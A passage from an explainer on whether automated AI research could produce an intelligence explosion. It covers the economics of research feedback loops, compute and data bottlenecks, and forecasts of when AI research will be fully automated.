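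The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Chan and colleagues point out that this assumption is natural when running a model gets cheaper, because the lab can then run more copies. But researchers usually measure the cost of *training* a model, and cheaper training gives the lab a more capable model rather than more copies. The derivation then has to treat greater capability as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. This could also understate the effect of greater capability, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

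### A worked example

If $\lambda$ is 1, meaning that extra researchers don't get in each other's way, the exponent in the growth equation is $\phi$, which equals $1 - 1/r$. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by $10^{1 - 1/r}$. The table starts with efficiency tripling every year, a common estimate of recent algorithmic progress.

| Returns to research effort (*r*) | Growth rate after each tenfold gain | Time for first tenfold gain | Time for second | Time for third |
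|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.15 times as high | 1.5 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1 | unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.7 | 0.37 times as high | 3.6 years | 9.6 years | 26 years |

If $r$ is 1.5, efficiency rises 1,000-fold in about 2.5 years, a gain that would have taken more than six years at the original pace. By then, progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start, and efficiency triples in about five weeks. If $r$ is 0.7, efficiency rises only about sixfold in the same 2.5 years.

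Chan and colleagues' calculation reaches a tenfold pace sooner, after about 1.5 years, because it starts from faster progress and uses exponents estimated from past research. Those estimates are very uncertain, and a modest error in $r$ matters a great deal because values of 0.7 and 1.5 lead to very different futures.

The value of $r$ determines what happens after automation, but automation itself could bring a large one-off jump in research effort. A frontier lab employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single lab's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems.

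Suppose effort jumped only tenfold, overnight, and $r$ was 0.7. In the simple model above, growth would immediately become ten times as fast, then start to slow. Even so, the first tenfold gain in efficiency would take about four months instead of 25, and growth would stay above its old pace for nearly two years. By then efficiency would have risen more than 200-fold.

So years of progress could still happen in a few months with $r$ below 1, although Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Automation would probably arrive more gradually than this, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make that progress much smaller.

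### The strength of the whole loop

The derivation of $r$ assumes that AI does all the research and that every gain in efficiency turns fully into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop these assumptions and examine each link in the loop separately. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is measured by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input.

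To get the strength of a chain of links, they multiply the elasticities. If 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.4% to research effort, then 1% more efficiency adds 0.8% to research effort. Call this product $p$. Existing technology also affects new discoveries directly, through $\phi$, so progress accelerates when

$$\phi + \lambda p > 1$$

which, as long as $\phi$ is below 1, is the same as

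$$r \times p > 1$$

If $p$ is 1, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, $A$, and the condition reduces to $r$ above 1. If $p$ is 0.8, as in the example, $r$ has to be above 1.25. While people still do much of the research, better models may add little to total effort, so an $r$ above 1 isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the whole product below 1 for now, though rising.

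Several loops can run at once, including the slower economic ones that run through revenue. Their effects add up, so two loops that would each fade alone might produce acceleration together. (When several quantities build up at once, the general test is whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities is above 1.) The elasticities can also change as technology improves, so a lab could meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

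Their model also separates the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that the economy needs. The loop requires only the first kind, so AI could rapidly become better at optimising code while improving much more slowly at work whose results are harder to check. Chalmers also anticipated this, noting that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities rise with it.

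### What shape would the growth take?

In the standard model, any growth that accelerates reaches infinity on a definite date. With $r$ at 1.5, growth in the worked example reaches infinity after about 2.7 years, only three months after the pace has risen tenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. An equation can describe part of a process well and fail later, as an exponential curve describes the start of an epidemic but not the end.

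Ord's main contribution is to show that growth can keep accelerating without efficiency becoming infinite at any date. In the standard model, accelerating growth leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date only because the equation raises $A$ to a fixed power. If progress is instead proportional to $A \log A$, growth is faster than any exponential, but efficiency stays finite at every date. This might happen if $A$ stood for the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

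The more important reason is that AI improves in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If each generation takes three months, a lab completes forty in ten years, and forty finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. To achieve infinite improvement by some date, the lab would have to complete infinitely many generations before then. It could do this if each generation took half as long as the last, but not if the generation time fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original, because those times add up without limit.

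Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, as when an agent rewrites the software that manages its own work, but he expects the gains from these to run out if the underlying model doesn't change. He finds it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It starts at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually it levels off as the remaining improvements run out.

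If Ord is right, the acceleration is a transition between two speeds, and the important unknown is the second speed. He suggests that policymakers might require labs to report their generation times. Growth rates alone are a poor guide to what comes next. A measure of AI capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern indefinitely without ever reaching infinity, even though it would look like the start of a runaway process.

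Whether progress looks explosive also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But each fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete, could even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening, if the model became perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

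Ord also questions the term "intelligence explosion". He writes that when $A$ stands for computational efficiency, the equations describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which a lab gets more and more work out of its chips. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods succeed in fields where no computer can check the answers.

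None of this rules out making years of progress in months, which wouldn't require growth to keep accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

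## What could stop or slow the feedback loop?

Several things could slow the loop, and a shortage of compute for experiments is probably the most serious. None has clearly stopped it so far. On the best available calculation, AI does not yet add enough to research effort for progress to keep speeding up by itself. But the calculation depends on some rough guesses, and AI's contribution is probably rising.

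### Diminishing returns

In most fields, ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied areas such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, each field needed many more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress because the easier discoveries came first.

AI research could still be different after full automation, because the workforce would grow as the technology improved. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand an automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The returns to research effort, $r$, measure whether such growth would outpace the rising difficulty of research.

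The main estimates of $r$ come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which applies the standard model to the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. In its simplest form, the method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Nobody has a direct record of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each field. Their central estimates of $r$ run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1.

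The 90% intervals for the three fields are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the third rules out an $r$ below 1. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. If researchers in a neighbouring field contributed a lot and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate will be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill themselves think the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

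Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, with $\lambda$ at 1.40 and $1 - \phi$ at 1.01, to project a tenfold pace of progress within about 1.5 years. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks odd. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and keeping the same $r$, about 1.4, lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The projection therefore holds up fairly well under that correction, but it wouldn't if $r$ were below 1.

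Current agents seem to hit diminishing returns sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment, published in July 2026, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may do better, but the results suggest that a lab can't make up for an agent's limits just by running it for longer.

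### Compute for experiments

A lab with a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips than it has today would have far more ideas than it could test. How much this would hold the lab back depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Research labour and compute are substitutes if good researchers can learn what they need from a few small, well-chosen experiments, and complements if every promising idea has to be tested at close to full scale.

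The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), measures this. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements and a fixed stock of chips, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers the lab adds. If labour and compute start out equally important, the ceiling is

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times the starting level. That is only 2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 16 if $\sigma$ is 0.8. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought and one of Chan's co-authors, gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.83. So people who agree that compute is a bottleneck may still disagree about almost everything that matters. A ceiling of 2 would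 be a modest speed-up, but a ceiling of 30 would leave plenty of room for an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how labs had responded to changing prices. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs greatly increased their compute per employee. They estimated a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

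They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Training runs had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation had become cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute as that price rose, so extra researchers probably can't replace these experiments. The new estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative $\sigma$, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

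The two estimates conflict because they measure experiments differently. The first is more plausible if researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments, and the second if each generation needs bigger tests. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear which condition holds. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other methods work only at large scale.

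The data can't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This weakens the second analysis most, because there it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 suggests a very different ratio. The error matters only if the true ratio changed over the decade, in which case the results of both analyses could be wrong.

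One reply to the whole objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) points out that they have done so in the past, so a lab could run more and more experiments on the same chips. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments as large as the latest models, because a lab would also use the better algorithms to improve those models, and an experiment at that scale would still take up the same share of its chips. The lab would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, because each improvement is a one-off gain. Learning from tests a thousandth of the full size, for example, would let it run a thousand times as many tests, but that number wouldn't keep growing unless the lab could learn from even smaller ones.

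Some newer evidence counts against the strictest versions of the bottleneck. METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, for example, Anthropic would already be close to the ceiling, even though its AI workforce is far from unlimited.

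That argument depends on how accurate the estimate is. The acceleration could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when models from other labs are included. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's compute for experiments presumably grew throughout the period, so nobody has yet seen what happens when AI labour grows without more chips. Davidson still thinks a compute bottleneck could appear later.

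### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small gains when it is low. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale.

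This is a problem for any historical estimate of $r$. Labs were increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year while they made this algorithmic progress. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, their compute would be roughly fixed, and some of the gains they used to credit to better algorithms would disappear. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more compute than the lab had.

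Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason for more optimism about progress with fixed compute. Labs may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that expected no more chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the ones it had, and automated researchers could do much of that work.

Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) uses invented numbers to show that the size of the problem also depends on how labs measure progress. A lab trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab had tested them at the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times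 as efficient. Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because labs probably compare models that are only months apart.

Even a difference of this size could matter, because the estimates of $r$ are close to 1. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an $r$ of 1.4 to just above 1. Labs could replace Davidson's invented numbers with real ones by publishing how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale.

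Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has given some evidence that recent gains did not depend on ever larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that the largest models may have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

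Kaplan's figures weaken the argument that algorithms only bring gains in much bigger training runs. They barely weaken the argument about compute for experiments, because a lab may need an enormous amount of compute to discover an algorithm that then needs little compute for training. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

OpenAI's recent progress is harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that its models' errors in predicting text from OpenAI's own codebase have fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. AI speeding up research could explain this, but a post in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation that is hard to dismiss. According to the post, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years,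 then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute at almost the same time. If so, the jump is weak evidence of what better algorithms could achieve on fixed compute.

### Data

Labs have relied heavily on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human experts can write new examples, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that outperforms them.

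In mathematics and coding, labs have partly overcome the shortage of data by checking answers automatically. AI research also suits this method quite well, since an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives a noisy answer. A shortage of data therefore seems less likely to stop AI systems from improving at AI research than at other things.

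Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument for this, and they think that better filtering of pretraining data gives a one-time boost. The tasks and automatic checks that labs build for post-training look more promising, since labs are only beginning to learn how to make them and AI systems could help.

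### The length of training runs

If every generation of models needed a full training run of three months, a lab could complete only four generations a year. For the lab to make ten years of progress in one year, each generation would have to add two and a half years' worth at today's pace. This isn't impossible, but each model would differ from the last far more than models do now.

More efficient training would shorten the runs only to the extent that a lab doesn't use the gain to train better models. If training becomes three times as efficient, a lab that used to spend three months on a run can train an equally good model in one month or a better one in three. Repeatedly post-training one model could avoid some of the wait, but Ord still expects the time per generation to reach a minimum.

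### Tasks that resist automation

AI might do most of AI research very quickly and still leave a few tasks to people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the total time. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, one task after another. If AI does 90 days' worth ten times as fast, those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 remain, so the project takes 19 days, about 5 times as fast as before. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 10.

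The ceiling on the speedup rises steeply as AI nears full automation. It is 2x when AI can do half the work, 10x at 90% and 100x at 99%. So a lab could automate most of its research and see a fairly modest acceleration, then a much larger one as AI took over the last few tasks. Modest gains at 80% automation would be poor evidence that full automation will also bring modest gains.

The law underestimates the speedup if people can share the remaining work. Staff who used to do the other 90 days of work could help with the last 10, which might then take only a day or two. This works for tasks that a lab can divide, such as checking many results, but not for a single decision that depends on one person understanding everything that came before.

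Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. This result is not evidence that automation will advance that fast. There are no good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

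Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough calculation of whether AI already contributes enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Their condition has the same form as the one for the whole loop in the previous section:

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

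Here $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the proportional increase in research effort a lab gets from one more ECI point. They set $r$ to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training compute and ECI, in which tripling compute added about 7 points. They assume tripling efficiency would add as many.

On these numbers, each additional point requires about 15% more efficiency. If $r$ is 1, each point must also raise research effort by about 15% to keep the growth rate steady, and by more than that for progress to accelerate. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

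Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has added to researchers' output by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. The two models are 16 points apart. If Anthropic's researchers now get four times as much done, as they said in the company's survey, each point added about 9% (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

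Every input to this estimate is uncertain. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and a twofold uplift would mean only about 4% per point. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It measured researchers' own output, but research effort also includes compute for experiments, so the same uplift raises total effort by less.

The value of $r$ matters just as much. The table shows how much each ECI point would have to add for other values, keeping the 6.5. (This is only a rough guide, since Ho and Whitfill's estimates count labour alone and Cunningham and colleagues also count compute.)

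| Returns to research effort (*r*) | Where the value comes from | Research effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Near the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges | 22% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 15% |
| 1.4 | Average exponents from Ho and Whitfill | 11% |
| 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 8% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency growing tenfold a year, inputs threefold | 7% |

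The loop would already be strong enough in the last two rows at 9% per point, but in none of the rows at 4%. The tenfold growth in the last row comes from a 2026 estimate by Ho, and it may overstate $r$ because labs have also increased their inputs. For example, OpenAI's internal use of coding agents has grown greatly. The 6.5 is also less certain than it looks, because many algorithms may work well only at large scale, in which case better algorithms and more compute aren't interchangeable.

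The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones. If the first eight points had added 4% each and the last eight 14%, the total uplift would still be about fourfold, but the loop would now be almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Davidson drew a similar conclusion from METR's assessment, since a moderate rise in ECI had apparently brought a large increase in useful research labour.

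Reasoning models, which labs train to work through a problem before answering, are another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* confirms the earlier jump, with the best ECI scores growing about 90% faster from April 2024.

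METR partly allows for this, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. But if nostalgebraist is right about most of the acceleration, the loop is weaker than METR's 80% implies. Anthropic's pace over the next year or so should help distinguish the two explanations. It would stay at its new level after a one-off benefit from a new training method, but would keep rising if the loop is strengthening.

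### Temporary and narrow acceleration

The loop could also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues' "growth spurts" could happen because AI is much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much compute as before (the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law). Progress would look very fast until the first process used so little compute that improving it further made little difference.

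Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If the code that runs on a lab's chips already reaches half the speed the hardware allows, research can at most double its speed. AI currently seems best at this kind of work, where it can measure each result quickly. New network designs take longer to test, but may have much more room for improvement. Early acceleration from faster code would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

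Acceleration could also last but stay narrow, because the loop needs only the skills that produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They imagine solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles alongside slow progress in messier fields.

Narrow skills might limit the loop as well as its effects. Agents that are good at raising benchmark scores may be poor at inventing new approaches to AI, so they could produce only narrow improvements. But a narrow system might discover a general method, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and that could make progress broader fairly quickly.

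### Help from hardware and the economy

The discussion so far has treated the stock of chips as fixed, but it is growing, and AI helps it grow by attracting money for more chips and helping to design them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out how the hardware and economic loops combine with the software loop, and Cunningham and colleagues use this method to add the economic loops to the condition for acceleration. With the 9% figure, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is enough for acceleration, so the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44.

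Nobody has measured whether they do. They look strong at the level of a single company, because AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But investors fund most of the labs' spending, so whether better models lead to more chips depends partly on how long investors stay confident. The effect is still faint in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

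Expanding hardware also faces physical and political limits. Data centres need land, power and permission, and local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Even without opposition, a new chip or data centre takes years. Hardware and revenue therefore can't add much to an acceleration that lasts only a few months. They matter more if a shortage of experiments slows the software loop, because the acceleration could resume as new chips arrive.

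## When do forecasters and AI researchers expect this, and how fast?

The best-known public forecasts now put the full automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028. Forecasters agree much less about what would follow. To predict an intelligence explosion, they have to predict when AI will be able to do all AI research, how much that will speed up progress, and how long the speed-up will last. One forecaster might expect full automation in 2027 but only a modest speed-up, because labs would still be short of chips for experiments. Another might expect a tenfold speed-up that ends after six months, when the available improvements run out.

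### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven interviewees through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

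Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because most of the people invited did not take part, and those already worried about the subject were presumably more willing to spend an hour on it. Sixteen of the 25 also expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, although only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

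The participants disagreed most about whether a clear path to automation already exists. Field reports in a follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), that 21 of them gave a clear answer, and 12 of those expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Lab staff mostly took this view. Academics more often thought that AI still needed a conceptual breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or the ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Fifteen participants distinguished between generating research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate.

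Neither group is neutral. Lab staff have seen one objection after another fail as their own models improved, but people who believe in the technology are also more likely to join a lab, and labs have investors to impress. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The year after the interviews went roughly as the lab staff expected for carrying out research, but it did much less to settle the argument about ideas.

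Participants also suggested milestones that would show automation was close. By August 2026, Field counted several as passed:

- Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. (One participant was already citing the result in his interview, so this was hardly a prediction.)
- The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.
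- The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a setup in which an agent changes some training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

These all show that AI can do something at least once, in favourable conditions. Other milestones were more demanding. One participant wanted to see AI invent a new approach to post-training and show it working on a model with about 30 billion weights. Another was waiting for a tenfold uplift. Some of Anthropic's staff now report one, though their figure is hard to believe.

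Ten of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected labs to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use, and only four expected a full public release. If the ten are right, outside forecasters will have less evidence when their forecasts matter most.

### When will AI research be fully automated?

The simplest forecasts extend a trend. Chan and colleagues use METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively conclude that AI will be able to complete AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

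The result depends heavily on the doubling time. From about 12 hours in early 2026, task length would grow to roughly three years of human work by mid-2028 if it doubled every three months, but only to about one month if it doubled every seven months, the old rate.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what length of task AI must be able to complete before it can take over research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, stopped relying on METR's measure alone for this reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear what length would correspond to automating even the coding part of research, or whether any finite length would. The measure is also becoming less useful, because few test tasks take people several days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving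 rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

Some forecasts are personal judgements. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Clark is unusually well placed to judge, but others can't test how much his estimate depends on each of his assumptions.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to take apart. The group defines its milestones by what a company would be willing to give up:

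- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

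METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This estimate changed Lifland and colleagues' minds the most, and they take it to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

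| Method | Main assumption | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated stay on trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point of capability adds more uplift than the last, as it has recently | July or December 2027 |
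| Full model | AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, and automation speeds it up further | February 2027 (median) |

The dates aren't independent, because most of the methods start from a few figures about one company, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it is the only one in the table that lets automation speed up further automation. It gives a later date when it is also required to match an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

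### How much has AI really sped up research?

All of this depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of progress. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute, so if training compute stays on trend, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments also stays on trend, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the productivity gain needed by now is about tenfold.

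This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. However, staff gave those estimates as emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he thinks people have read too much into them. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up frontier models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree.

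When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates from this that frontier AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. These figures are probably too low, because the comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

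He argues that Anthropic has probably increased its compute for experiments faster than usual, too. METR's assessment didn't rule this out, and a lab whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the pace has doubled, this still leaves a factor of about 1.6 to explain, so the argument weakens the case for a large AI effect but doesn't eliminate it.

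Tadepalli's other main objection is that the forecast for TED-AI also covers fields where data are hard to collect and results are hard to check. This objection would stand even if METR's estimate were exactly right, because the estimate concerns only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research will be automated but doubt that other fields will quickly follow, and METR's findings are not evidence against that doubt. A forecast of a SAR in 2027 is therefore much easier to defend than a forecast of TED-AI in the same year.

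### How fast would progress be, and for how long?

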